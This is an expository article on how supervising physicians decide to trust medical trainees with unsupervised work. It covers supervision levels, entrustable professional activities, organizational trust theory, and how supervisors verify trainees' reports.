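# What drives supervising physicians' decisions to trust trainees with unsupervised work

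## How doctors in training are supervised and entrusted with work

Medical trainees, who are either medical students or doctors still in training, learn by treating real patients under supervision. The supervisor (an "attending" in North American hospitals) is the physician responsible for the trainee's work. As trainees advance, supervisors move from being in the same room, to being within reach, to hearing about the case afterwards. They decide how much independence to allow for a particular task and occasion largely by judging how much to trust the particular trainee. Medical educators call this an entrustment decision, and since about 2008 researchers have tried to establish what supervisors base it on.

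### A call at night

*Balancing Supervision and Independence in Residency Training* (Buchanan and Michelfelder, 2015) describes an invented but ordinary case. Chad, a doctor in his first year of specialty training in emergency medicine, is on duty overnight when a mother brings in her four-year-old daughter with a high fever and an earache. He starts antibiotics and keeps the girl under observation, but over the next couple of hours she seems to get worse, and he begins to worry about meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. To rule it out he would need to do a spinal tap, or lumbar puncture, passing a needle into her lower back to draw fluid. He hesitates to phone Dr. Gardner, the physician on call, because it is late and he does not want to look incapable of deciding for himself. When he does call, she listens to his summary, tells him it is most likely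 an ordinary ear infection, and advises him to wait and watch. An hour later, still uneasy, he performs the tap anyway with a nurse's help. It goes smoothly and the result is negative.

Dr. Gardner had not seen the child and knew only what Chad told her, so her advice depended on her estimates of how sick the girl was and how well a first-year doctor could judge that. A trainee who mistakes an earache for something worse might give much the same summary over the phone as one who has caught meningitis early. Dr. Gardner could have told Chad to go ahead alone or driven in to supervise, but she told him to hold off.

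Buchanan and Michelfelder fault both doctors, Chad for performing an invasive procedure against instructions and Dr. Gardner for neither inviting him to call back nor offering to come in. If the test had come back positive, they would have her give Chad the same reprimand but also reconsider how much independence he merited. Yet Chad's reasoning would have been the same either way, and only the child's illness would have differed. Much of what a supervisor gets to see is single outcomes, which are weak evidence of a trainee's judgment.

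### From student to independent physician

Medical students examine patients and propose treatments, but someone more senior approves nearly every decision, as Fogelson, a physician, wrote in *Autonomy versus supervision for residents is a fine line* (2010). After medical school, students become residents, who are trainees in a specialty. Residents are physicians and can immediately write orders that others carry out without a second signature. Hospitals count their progress in postgraduate years (PGY), so a first-year resident is a PGY1 or "intern". Residents begin independent practice the day they graduate from residency, but according to *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*, the autonomy they have had until then varies widely.

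Written rules set minimum standards for supervising trainees. The policy of SIU School of Medicine (2025), in Illinois, lets individual hospitals and training programs add their own requirements to its minimum, and it makes program directors responsible for monitoring supervision at every teaching site. Upstate Medical University, in New York State, lists situations in which interns must notify a resident, fellow or attending, and residents must notify a fellow or attending. Under UCSF's *Resident Supervision Guidelines* for general surgery, the attending must still decide case by case whether a patient needs closer supervision than the minimum, taking into account the resident's competence and level of training. Research on entrustment is mostly about the judgments supervisors make beyond these minimum requirements.

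Programs also assign responsibility by seniority. *Use of graded responsibility and common entrustment considerations*, a survey of US emergency medicine programs, found that 26 programs, about 30%, let only some of their residents manage critically ill medical patients. Of these programs, 88% rated the resident's year of training as extremely or very important in choosing who qualified. No more than 36% rated any other criterion that highly. Year of training is easy to check, but residents in the same year can differ a good deal in skill.

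*Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training* (Ten Cate, Hart and colleagues, 2016), a framework paper by thirteen medical educators, uses "unsupervised" to mean only that educational supervision, the kind a teacher gives a learner, has faded. The department and the hospital still oversee the trainee, as they do fully qualified doctors. Someone may review the chart the next day, and the trainee still reports on what happened, but there is no longer a supervisor who could step in before a mistake reaches the patient.

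### The five levels of supervision

Educators commonly describe the path in five levels, which ten Cate and colleagues compiled from earlier publications. The examples below apply the levels to the procedure Chad performed.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Where the supervisor is | Example: lumbar puncture in a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe | Doing the task | A student watches the supervisor place the needle |
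| 2 | Act under direct supervision | In the room, able to take over | A new resident places the needle while the supervisor stands at the bedside |
| 3 | Act under indirect supervision | Outside the room but available within minutes, or by phone for advice | A resident does the tap while the supervisor sees another patient down the hall |
| 4 | Act without supervision | Not available at short notice | A senior resident does the tap at night and reports it in the morning |
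| 5 | Supervise others | Leaves the teaching to the trainee | A senior resident talks an intern through the tap |

Within level 3, a supervisor may begin by checking everything the trainee found, then check only the key findings, and eventually check nothing. Specialties also adapt the wording of the levels. In the emergency medicine version in *Integration of Entrustable Professional Activities with the Milestones for Emergency Medicine Residents*, level 1 means the trainee may not perform the activity at all.

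Chad's tap looked like level 4 because he acted alone and his supervisor read about it in the chart the next morning, but he had taken on that level of independence without anyone granting it.

On traditional rating forms, supervisors rate a trainee from poor to excellent. With the five levels, they instead judge how much supervision the trainee needs, as clinicians already do many times a day. This judgment is about the future, and Schumacher (2024), in *Entrustable professional activities*, distinguishes it from a report of how a trainee has performed or how much help a supervisor gave. Ten Cate (2006), in *Trust, competence, and the supervisor's role in postgraduate training*, argued that the decision to leave a resident with a patient draws on much more than tests of competence. He asked readers to picture two residents on a night shift, each facing a critical emergency, one with top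 grades in knowledge and skills and the other a grade lower.

### What supervisors hand over, and for how long

Supervisors trust trainees with specific kinds of work. A resident may be ready to run a clinic but not to intubate. Around 2000, medical schools in many countries adopted lists of competencies that every doctor should have, such as communication or professionalism. Critics objected that the lists did not translate into doctors' daily work. Entrustable professional activities (EPAs) were introduced in 2005 in response. *Entrustable professional activities and entrustment decision-making for competency-based education* (Ten Cate and Hennus, 2024) defines them as units of professional practice that a supervisor may hand to trainees once they show the competencies to carry them out unsupervised. Unlike a competency, which is a quality of a person, an EPA is a piece of work, and most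 work requires several competencies at once.

*Entrustment as Assessment* (ten Cate, 2016) gives lumbar puncture in a child as an example of an entrustable professional activity (EPA), and lists technical skill, collaboration and communication as the main competencies behind it. Its other examples are anesthesia for a patient with life-threatening disease and chairing a family meeting in rehabilitation medicine. For each, the assessor asks whether the trainee can do it without supervision, and why or why not. A favorable answer gives the trainee both the right and the duty to act, which an exam grade does not. By the time ten Cate, Burch and colleagues (2024) edited *Entrustable Professional Activities and Entrustment Decision-Making in Health Professions Education*, educators on every continent had proposed, piloted or adopted EPAs, and nurses, dentists and veterinarians were using them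 too.

One of the two kinds of entrustment decision is the ad hoc decision, which a supervisor makes on the spot for one task and one patient. In an example from *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, a senior medical student is to take a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor can sit in, or can let the student go alone and judge from the student's summary whether the interview went well. If the patient were instead a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain, the supervisor might well decide differently about the same student. Ad hoc decisions set no precedent, and a supervisor can reverse one the next day. They often go unspoken, although Jonker, Klasen and colleagues (2024), in *Entrustment with health care tasks*, stress that many are deliberate and that trainee and supervisor negotiate them.

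A summative entrustment decision is a formal ruling that a trainee may carry out a type of task at a stated level of supervision. Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, compare it to a license to practice that covers a single entrustable professional activity (EPA). A group usually makes the decision, typically a clinical competency committee of faculty members who review the trainee's record. The committee should rely on grounded trust, which is trust based on long experience with the trainee, and on evidence from several sources. That evidence includes a record of past ad hoc decisions, so whatever distorts these daily decisions can also distort the formal ones.

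Practice lags behind the scheme. According to *“Languaging” tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* (2020), Dutch programs were centering assessment on summative decisions, while North American programs formally used only ad hoc ones. In *Entrustment of the on-call senior medical resident role*, Huda, Faden and Goldszmidt (2017) observed that many institutions had no standard assessment before they put a senior resident in charge of admissions and junior trainees overnight. A resident there could start the role without anyone having formally decided that he or she was ready.

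### Why error is costly in both directions

The best-known case of trust given too early is the death of Libby Zion, a college student who died in a US hospital in 1984 under the care of first- and second-year residents working without supervision. Her death led to limits on residents' working hours and to supervision standards. Lecture slides from the American College of Osteopathic Internists (ACOI) cite a review of malpractice cases in which inadequate supervision accounted for 54% of the claims. Because malpractice claims leave out the cases that loosely supervised residents handled well, this figure does not measure how risky a given degree of freedom is.

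AFMC (2022), the association of Canada's medical faculties, warns that learners develop more slowly when supervisors will not give them appropriate responsibility. The literature review *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* links micromanagement to frustrated trainees who are poorly prepared for independent practice, and minimal supervision to unsafe care and trainees who feel overwhelmed. In *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process*, Cianciolo and Kegg (2013) illustrate how micromanagement can frustrate a trainee. An emergency physician who has had bad experiences with residents from other specialties closely watches a visiting orthopedics resident. She improves, but he keeps watching her just as closely. She concludes that nothing she does will change his mind, so she does enough to pass and stops trying to learn more.

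That illustration isn't data, and the evidence on readiness is mostly opinion. Ten Cate and colleagues cite a survey in which directors of surgical fellowships, the further training that many surgeons take after residency, considered new fellows unready in many respects. *Perceptions of UK medical graduates’ preparedness for practice* reports that graduates at the end of their first year of work still worried about being the first doctor to reach an acutely sick patient. They had learned in a peripheral role on a team during the day, but suddenly had a central role at night. Neither finding isolates supervision as the cause.

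Some evidence suggests that closer supervision need not reduce learning, at least when the supervisor uses the time to teach. A systematic review summarized in the ACOI slides found only 14 articles describing clinical supervision. In settings where attendings already supervised, such as clinics and surgery, closer supervision improved both patient care and education. Only one study had looked at adding attending supervision at night, and the effects on trainees and patients were unclear.

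Supervisors have more reason to worry about trusting a trainee too soon than too late. When a trainee harms a patient, the harm surfaces within hours or days and the supervisor answers for it. When a graduate turns out unready, the patients who suffer are at another hospital, in a later year. This difference should make supervisors cautious, and ten Cate and colleagues report that supervision has tightened over recent decades, partly from fear of litigation. *Graded autonomy in medical education* (Halpern and Detsky, 2014) describes the gradual loss of the older model, in which residents took on responsibility by degrees, during the years of regulation that followed the Zion case.

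### Five groups of factors

What, then, moves a supervisor toward yes or no? Hauer, Ten Cate and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding trust as an essential element of trainee supervision and learning*, had already reviewed the factors that influence a supervisor's trust. Ten Cate and colleagues built on that review, on other studies, and on their own discussions at a two-day meeting in September 2013, and sorted the factors into five groups:

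- The trainee. Competence, reliability, honesty, and knowing one's limits and asking for help come first, as the foundation of any entrustment decision. Six more follow, including empathy with patients, self-confidence, and how the trainee deals with mistakes.
- The supervisor. This covers clinical and teaching experience, a general readiness to rely on other people, and any memory of a trainee's error that ended badly.
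- The relationship between them, chiefly how long and how closely the two have worked together and whether they expect the same things.
- The context, such as staffing, workload, legal constraints and the time of day.
- The task: how complex and urgent it is, how often it comes up, and how fragile the patient is.

All five were present in the phone call. Dr. Gardner was weighing a first-year resident's judgment, late at night, about an invasive procedure on a small child. She also seems to have brought to the call a belief about young doctors that predates Chad, since in the morning she mutters that they always jump to rare and dire diagnoses.

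The list does not weight its factors. Each was included because a study reported it or experts at the meeting thought it mattered, so the ten entries for the trainee and three for the relationship reflect how much people have written about each. The weights matter a great deal because the factors that should count depend on the type of decision. A fragile patient or a short-staffed ward can properly influence an ad hoc decision, but ten Cate and colleagues say that a summative decision should aim to consider the trainee alone. If the supervisor's temperament or the hour of the day explains much of who gets trusted, a formal record built from such decisions describes the trainee less well than it appears to.

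Kleijer and colleagues note that in large sets of workplace ratings, differences between raters often explain more of the variation in scores than differences between trainees. They add that some of this disagreement is legitimate, because two experienced physicians can notice different but equally real things about the same resident.

How much each group of factors counts is therefore the central question, but it is hard to answer. Supervisors decide quickly and often tacitly, so their own accounts may leave out some of their reasons. The factors also occur together. A surgeon who lets a trusted senior resident operate alone on a routine case on a quiet morning is responding to skill, acquaintance, an easy task and a light schedule, and an observer could not tell from that one morning which of them led to the decision. Researchers have tried to separate the factors by interviewing supervisors,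 having them rank qualities, showing them scripted trainees, analyzing thousands of ratings, and observing supervisors in wards and operating rooms.

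## Theories of trust and risk

To separate the factors behind an entrustment decision, researchers need a theory of how those factors combine, and the one they cite most often comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, based on the expectation that they will do something important, whether or not they can be monitored or controlled. In a hospital, the important thing is a patient's care, and supervisors are vulnerable because they answer for their trainees' mistakes.

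Trust in this sense differs from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, so employees hide bad news from him. Trust also differs from cooperation, since an employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Mayer and colleagues add that strict controls can keep trust from developing, because observers attribute good conduct to the controls. A resident who examines patients thoroughly while the attending watches has therefore shown less about how she works alone than the attending might suppose.

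### Ability, benevolence, integrity and propensity

Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three perceived qualities of the person trusted:

- Ability is the set of skills that a person has in a particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish motive.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Consistently selfish behavior does not count.

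Benevolence needs some adjustment for medicine, because a supervisor cares more about the trainee's goodwill toward the patient than toward herself. In *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024) therefore interpret it as good intentions toward the goals that supervisor and trainee share, mainly patient care and secondarily learning.

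The fourth component, propensity to trust, is the trusting person's general readiness to rely on others, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a stable trait. It matters most when two people have just met and have nothing else to go on, but it can also decide a doubtful case later. Some of this readiness may vary from day to day, however. Baer, Sessions and colleagues (2022) found that what employees were striving for on a given day, such as achievement or security, changed their willingness to take risks that day, and with it their trust in coworkers.

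People also learn about each quality at a different time. They can judge a new colleague's integrity early, from third parties and from watching how the colleague treats others. Learning about benevolence takes direct dealings with the person, so Mayer and colleagues expect its influence on trust to grow as the relationship develops.

They leave open how far strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. They argue that a serious lack of any of the three can undermine trust, but that a meaningful amount of trust can sometimes develop without high levels of all three. *Effects of benevolence, integrity, and ability on trust‐in‐supervisor*, a study of employees' trust in their bosses, suggests that benevolence was necessary but not sufficient, and that bosses also needed high integrity or high ability. If supervisors judge trainees in a similar way, assigning a weight to each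 quality will misdescribe their judgments, because no amount of skill would compensate for the lack of an essential quality.

### Weighing trust against risk

Mayer and colleagues separate trust, which is the attitude of being willing to take a risk, from risk taking, which is behavior such as handing an employee an important account. Only the behavior exposes the manager to loss. In their model, whether trust leads to risk taking depends on perceived risk, meaning the likely gains and losses in the situation apart from anything to do with the particular person. If trust exceeds perceived risk, the manager hands over the account, and otherwise keeps it.

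The rule explains how a supervisor can treat the same trainee differently within an hour. Dr. Gardner might have readily let Chad draw blood from the feverish girl but refused to let him do the spinal tap. Her opinion of him need not have changed, since a needle near the spinal cord raises the risk she weighs against her trust.

But trust and perceived risk are not measured in the same unit. Mayer and colleagues suggest measuring trust by asking people how willing they are to be vulnerable, and either measuring perceived risk with separate questions or holding it constant in a simulation. The rule can therefore predict that a more trusted trainee will get more independence at equal risk, but not when a given supervisor will let a trainee work unsupervised.

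In this scheme, monitoring counts as a lack of risk taking, so the five levels of supervision can be read as a rough scale of how much risk the supervisor accepts. They are a poor measure of trust itself. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, by Holzhausen and colleagues (2017), gives the example of a supervisor who hands an urgent task to an inexperienced trainee because nobody else is around. Judged by the level of supervision alone, this supervisor would appear to have great confidence in the trainee.

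Finally, the outcome of one decision to trust influences the next. When an employee handles a critical task well, the manager thinks better of the employee's ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on what seems to explain the success. When the task goes badly, the manager's opinion drops. This is a plausible description of what people do, but a single outcome reveals little about judgment, as Chad's case showed, which limits its use as a way of learning who deserves trust.

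### What 132 samples showed

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) pooled 132 independent samples of adults in work settings to measure how strongly each component is related to trust. The first column below gives correlations, corrected for imprecise questionnaires, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The second column gives each component's weight, which is how many standard deviations trust rises when that component rises by one standard deviation and the other three are held constant.

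| Component | Correlation with trust | Weight with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Propensity to trust | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Each of the four contributed independently. Propensity still had a small effect even when people had information about the other person.

The three qualities look almost equal in the first column and quite unequal in the second because they overlap heavily, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.68. People who rated someone as able usually rated the same person as honest and caring. Perhaps good colleagues tend to be good in all three respects, or perhaps a favorable general impression raises every rating. Gin and colleagues describe the same difficulty in studies of patients' trust in their doctors, where researchers can describe competence and caring as distinct qualities, but the two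 merge into a single dimension in the data. The small weight for integrity is therefore weak evidence that honesty matters less than skill.

Trust was less closely linked to behavior. It correlated at 0.42 with risk taking across 13 samples and 1,384 people, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation in risk taking. The behaviors that Colquitt and colleagues counted as risk taking included delegating an important task and choosing not to monitor, both close to what a supervisor does with a resident. With trust held constant, ability and integrity were still weakly linked to risk taking (0.12 and 0.15). Mayer and colleagues had expected these qualities to affect risk taking entirely through trust, but they seem to do so only in part.

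These figures may not apply directly to hospitals, because the people being trusted were leaders or coworkers. A supervising physician trusts someone junior, and that difference may matter. Integrity correlated with trust at 0.67 for leaders but only 0.13 for coworkers, though the coworker figure rests on four samples. In many of the studies, the same person also rated both the colleague's qualities and their own trust at one point in time, which can inflate the correlations and leaves it unclear which causes which.

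### From trust to a level of supervision

In *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process*, the medical educators Cianciolo and Kegg rearrange these components into the order in which a supervisor might use them. The supervisor first judges whether the trainee is ready, based on direct observation and on indirect signs such as case presentations, colleagues' opinions and year of training. The supervisor then chooses how to limit the remaining risk, for example by double-checking the work, watching more closely or taking over.

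An emergency physician kept watching an orthopedics resident who was seeing a 65-year-old man with abdominal pain. Colleagues had told the physician that the resident seemed professional but might struggle with patients who had no clear diagnosis yet. Their comments gave him secondhand evidence about the resident's readiness. His earlier regrets about residents from other specialties and his dislike of risk influenced the second step, his decision to follow up with the patient faster and more thoroughly than usual.

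Cianciolo and Kegg also recommend that supervisors give more weight to observed behavior when judging readiness, and that their own character have less influence on how they choose to supervise. They propose a half-hour training exercise using short videos of scripted residents. Supervisors would judge each resident's readiness from background information, judge it again after the video, and then choose how closely to supervise. Feedback would show them how well they had used each kind of evidence. Cianciolo and Kegg also watched emergency physicians teach and saw different styles of oversight. Some physicians take over completely, others hand over only the simple decisions, and others ask questions that lead the trainee to the missed step. Two supervisors with the same doubts about a resident could therefore give that resident very different amounts of practice.

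Holzhausen and colleagues bring in Mayer's distinction between willingness and action. Their sequence, applied to a student who is to take a patient's history, runs as follows:

1. The supervisor judges the student. Could the student upset or confuse the patient, or miss a significant finding? Would the supervisor base treatment on the student's report?
2. This judgment, the supervisor's own disposition and their experience together produce an intention to entrust.
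3. The supervisor weighs that intention against the risk of this case: how complex and urgent it is, and what help is at hand.
4. The result is a level of supervision, and what happens next colors later decisions.

The sequence lets researchers test whether a factor changes the intention, the perceived risk, or both. A heavy workload, for instance, should change how much supervision a student gets without changing the supervisor's opinion of the student. Holzhausen and colleagues also suggest comparing decisions within one type of setting at a time. Supervision may depend less on who the trainee is in an intensive care unit at night than in a daytime clinic where attendings and residents work as a team.

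They present this as a framework to test and do not know how large the effects are. Real supervisors may also skip steps or reorder them, for example by deciding that a case is too dangerous for any trainee before considering the particular trainee.

### Presumptive, initial and grounded trust

Supervisors often have to judge a trainee on very little. Medical educators distinguish three kinds of trust by the evidence behind them.

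Presumptive trust rests on credentials alone. An attending who has never met the resident on duty knows that she graduated from medical school and reached her third year, and assumes that she can do what third-year residents do. Patients have even less choice, because they cannot see a trainee's record and must rely on the hospital to have checked it. Presumptive trust is therefore vulnerable to poor judgment by whoever issued the credential. Gin and colleagues report that ten Cate asked clinical educators at workshops and conferences in 2022 and 2023 whether they had ever signed off a trainee's program or rotation without full confidence that the trainee had met critical objectives. Many of the 329 who answered remembered doing so. The polls were informal and included only people who attended, so they cannot establish how common the practice is, but the next supervisor receives each such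 sign-off as if it were a firm judgment.

Initial trust is based on first impressions of the particular trainee. A fluent first case presentation may lead the supervisor to assume that the trainee also examines patients carefully and reports honestly. This is the halo effect, in which one early or general impression influences the judgment of other qualities. A bad first impression can also perpetuate itself. Mayer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that distrustful bosses monitor employees, who resent it and may retaliate, and that the bosses keep monitoring because they expect this. In a hospital, the cycle can continue without retaliation, because a closely watched resident gets no chance to show what she can do unsupervised, and the supervisor never sees evidence that would change his mind.

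Grounded trust, which comes from long experience, is the best founded of the three, but it takes time that short rotations may not allow. Supervisors can also extend it to skills they haven't observed. Ability is specific to a domain, so a year of watching a resident run a clinic well is little evidence of her skill at intubation. Grounded trust also doesn't adjust automatically when circumstances change. In a residency program that had used formal entrustment for more than a decade, *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* found that faculty tended to favor informal decisions because they could reconsider them, while formal entrustment felt fixed.

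### Why trusting differs from betting

Gin and colleagues argue that trust is more than a calculation of risk. An investor may buy shares in a company she distrusts because she expects the price to rise, and a short seller profits when a company fails. Both accept risk, and both depend on what others do. They can also assess others' ability and integrity, but on this view they don't need to believe in others' benevolence. To trust a trainee, a supervisor must believe that the trainee will approach the task with good intentions toward the patient, and must hold that belief within a relationship in which supervisor and trainee both have obligations.

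One could reply that a careful bettor would also count good intentions, since they predict good results. For a single decision about a single task, the two accounts may well lead to the same level of supervision. They differ over what happens after the decision, because a supervisor, unlike a bettor, can still change the result.

Mayer's definition of trust applies whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other. Clinical entrustment differs because a supervisor nearby can step in, but only if someone tells her she is needed. Gin and colleagues therefore give a central place to humility, one of the five qualities in the A RICH list of what makes a trainee trustworthy. Humility includes discernment of limitations, which means knowing what one cannot safely do and calling for help in time.

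### An illustration: the weaker trainee who calls

In this invented example, trainee A gets into difficulty in 4% of cases and calls for help in time in a quarter of those, so 3% of all cases end in difficulty with no rescue. Trainee B is clinically weaker and gets into difficulty in 8% of cases, but calls in time in 80% of those, so 1.6% of all cases go unrescued. With a supervisor nearby, B's patients are safer, although B gets into difficulty twice as often.

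In general, if *d* is the share of cases with difficulty, *c* the share of difficulties in which the trainee calls in time, and *r* the share of those calls in which help actually averts the harm, then the share of unrescued cases is *d*(1 − *cr*). The figures above assume that help always works (*r* = 1). As help becomes less reliable, B's advantage shrinks and then reverses:

| Timely calls in which help averts the harm | A: unrescued cases | B: unrescued cases |
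|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Three quarters | 3.25% | 3.2% |
| Half | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| None | 4.0% | 8.0% |

The two trainees are equally safe when help works about 74% of the time. Below that, skill matters more. Help can fall below that rate when nobody is within reach, as on a night shift where the supervisor is an hour away, or when the damage is complete before anyone can respond, as when a trainee cuts a major vessel that no one can repair in time. Gin and colleagues include "amenability to correction" among the task features that bear on entrustment, and the table shows why. A supervisor could sensibly prefer B for managing a ward patient whose condition changes over hours and A for a procedure with one irreversible step.

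The arithmetic treats all unrescued difficulties as equally harmful and ignores the burden of needless calls. It also covers only trouble that has already begun. A trainee who knows her limits may decline the task beforehand, which protects the patient even when no help is near.

A supervisor would have trouble telling which trainee is safer. Over 100 cases, A would phone for help once and B six or seven times, so anyone who takes calls as a sign of weakness will rank A higher. Bad outcomes would correct that impression slowly. If cases are independent, A has a 54% chance of getting through 20 of them without an unrescued difficulty, compared with 72% for B. After a month of good results, a supervisor could easily be more confident in A, the more dangerous trainee.

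### Govaerts's objections

In *Trust, entrustment decisions and a few things we shouldn’t forget*, Govaerts (2017) commented on the model that Holzhausen and colleagues published in the same journal issue. Clinicians like the idea of entrustment because they already make such decisions every day, but Govaerts warns that this does not mean they make them well. Experience alone does not produce expertise, either in treating patients or in judging performance, and supervisors need long-term coaching and feedback to develop it.

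The feedback loop in Mayer's model adds to this worry, because experience could make supervisors more cautious without making their judgments more accurate. A supervisor who trusts too readily will eventually see a patient come to harm, but one who trusts too little never learns how the trainee would have managed alone.

Govaerts also objects to considering only the supervisor and trainee. Hospitals that prize independence and efficiency leave little time for direct observation, and Govaerts conjectures that their culture may be the key factor in whether entrustment decisions deserve confidence. Later research gives this some support. *A Qualitative Systematic Review of the Role of Entrustment* (2026) found that educators in several health professions often relied on tacit impressions, shared histories and their team's expectations. The review treats such subjectivity as unavoidable and even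 necessary, whereas Govaerts stresses training judgment and reorganizing the work around it.

Govaerts adds that organizational researchers usually regard trust as a substitute for control that saves the effort of monitoring. That appeals to hospitals under pressure to cut costs, but a trainee also needs psychological safety, an atmosphere in which people can ask questions and admit mistakes. Gin and colleagues likewise stress that trainees must be able to trust their supervisors, because they are torn between wanting to perform well and wanting honest feedback on what they cannot do. Whether a trainee calls for help therefore depends partly on the supervisor. Chad put off phoning Dr. Gardner because he feared looking incapable. In the illustration, if a few irritated answers on the phone cut B's rate of timely calls from 80% to below 62.5%, B would become the more dangerous of the two trainees,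 with no change in clinical skill.

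## What supervisors say they look for in a trainee

Mayer and colleagues derived ability, benevolence and integrity from research on organizations in general. In *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (2008), Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues studied hospital teams using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their categories from what they see and hear. They first observed 88 members of teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine for 216 hours of clinical work and briefly interviewed 65 participants. They then held 36 in-depth interviews, using video vignettes to prompt discussion.

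Supervisors in the study considered four dimensions when judging whether to trust a trainee to work independently: knowledge and skill, discernment of limitations, truthfulness, and conscientiousness. *The Pediatrics Milestone Project*, from the US bodies that accredit residency programs (the ACGME) and certify pediatricians (the American Board of Pediatrics), later described how each dimension shows in a trainee's behavior at four levels. The table gives the lowest and highest levels.

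| Dimension | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skill | Lacks what the task requires | Performs as expected without direct supervision |
| Discernment of limitations | Is unaware of gaps in knowledge or skill | Points out gaps unprompted and explains what they could mean for the patient |
| Truthfulness | Gives an incomplete account or hides uncertainty | Contacts others unprompted to report findings, including what is uncertain or missing |
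| Conscientiousness | Gathers incomplete data or leaves tasks unfinished, even when prompted | Gathers data thoroughly, finishes tasks and reports back without prompting |

Knowledge and skill correspond to what Mayer calls ability, and truthfulness and conscientiousness fall roughly under integrity. Discernment has no counterpart among Mayer's three qualities. It takes more than admitting ignorance, since a trainee at the second-highest level of discernment volunteers that she doesn't know something but does not see how the gap could affect this patient.

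A trainee can be strong on one dimension and weak on another, and the ACGME and American Board of Pediatrics warn that a single encounter may reveal only some of them. In one of their examples, a resident phones her supervisor at home about a patient she has admitted. Key laboratory results are missing, and the supervisor asks her to find them and report back. When asked again on rounds several hours later, she says the results are normal but she can't find them in her papers. The two organizations rate her conscientiousness at the lowest level and her discernment and truthfulness one level higher. But the supervisor can't tell from her answer whether she looked up the results and mislaid the sheet, which would make her merely disorganized, or never looked and is making up data about a patient.

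### Language as a cue

Kennedy and colleagues also found that supervisors relied on trainees' language to judge their trustworthiness. Supervisors get much of their information about a patient through conversation. After examining a patient, a trainee presents the case by summarizing the history, findings and test results and proposing a plan. The supervisor can notice what the trainee includes, how she organizes it, and whether she separates what she knows from what she assumes.

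As an example of a language cue, the ACGME and American Board of Pediatrics describe a trainee who answers a specific question with a general reassurance. The supervisor asks about a particular blood test, and the trainee replies that all the laboratory tests were normal, when in fact the technician could not draw enough blood to run that test. They add that beginners often feel pressure not to ask questions or bother a supervisor, so a trainee who is hiding uncertainty can look deceptive. They advise supervisors to ask openly what the trainee is unsure of before judging her honesty.

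Supervisors also look for cues by asking trainees questions. *Questioning Competence* (2007) examined this questioning in 26 recorded case presentations in emergency medicine. A good question can show whether a trainee understands her own plan. One attending physician in a later study worried when residents could not explain their decisions to him.

*How Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?* (Choo, Arora and colleagues, 2014) analyzed interviews from 2006 with 90 internal medicine residents and attendings at the University of Chicago. Interviewees described two or three important decisions from their most recent night on call and answered questions about trust and autonomy. Several attendings described an early "litmus test" in which they paid close attention to the resident's first night on call and the following day, then let that impression guide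 how closely they supervised for the rest of the rotation. One attending mainly wanted to know whether the resident could tell a sick patient from one who was not.

A case presentation is only indirect evidence of what happened at the bedside. A trainee who listened carelessly to a patient's lungs can still report fluently that they are clear. *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, a set of guidelines for teachers, notes that supervisors often infer how well a learner takes a history or examines a patient from the presentation alone. They may also infer how she treats patients from how she treats colleagues. The guidelines recommend watching the skill itself.

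The same problem arises in handovers, when one clinician passes responsibility for a patient to another. *It sounds like a good handover but can I trust it* points out that a confident, well-organized handover may contain wrong information and unsafe recommendations. Researchers can check a simulated handover against the patient's true details, but on a ward the receiving clinician can check it only by assessing the patient afterwards. When the paper appeared, no workplace study had tested whether handovers that sounded good were also accurate and safe.

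The ACGME and American Board of Pediatrics compare language cues to an unstandardized oral exam. The supervisor hears a small sample of the trainee's work, may generalize from one performance, and may mark the trainee down for not meeting unstated expectations.

### Checking the account

Some supervisors therefore check the facts themselves, and may read the laboratory results, vital signs and nursing notes before the trainee presents the case. One attending interviewed by Choo and colleagues looked for changes such as a two-gram drop in hemoglobin, which can be a sign of bleeding, and waited to see whether the residents would mention it. If they didn't, he raised it himself and became more involved in the patient's care.

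Such a check compares the resident's account with the record, but a mismatch can have several causes. The resident may not have looked, may have looked but missed the significance, or may have chosen to say nothing. Attendings in Chicago used these checks to judge honesty, attention to detail and reliability in following orders, so a single missed result could count against a resident on all three.

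A few checks that find no errors are also weak evidence that a trainee reports accurately. If a trainee misreports one result in 20 and the supervisor checks ten at random, the chance of finding no error is about 60% (0.95^10). The supervisor would have to check 59 results for a 95% chance of catching at least one error. The ACGME and American Board of Pediatrics concede that supervisors may judge truthfulness most accurately when they have clear evidence that a trainee was untruthful.

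One attending complained that residents know more about the patients than he does and can "spin" what they tell him, which is hard to untangle unless he treats them like hostile witnesses in court. He worried more about residents leaving things out than about them inventing results. A resident who wants a patient to go home might say that the fever has gone, which the chart would confirm, but not mention that the patient still cannot walk unaided.

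### What earns trust in the operating room

*Surgeon and trainee perspectives on intraoperative education* (Ealing, Whereat and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 qualitative studies, covering 1,592 surgeons and trainees, and found that what trainees say affects trust even in surgery, where supervisors can watch their hands. It found that trainees built trust over time through seniority, initiative and confidence. They kept it during an operation by making safe progress, slowing down for the important steps, following instructions and explaining their decisions aloud.

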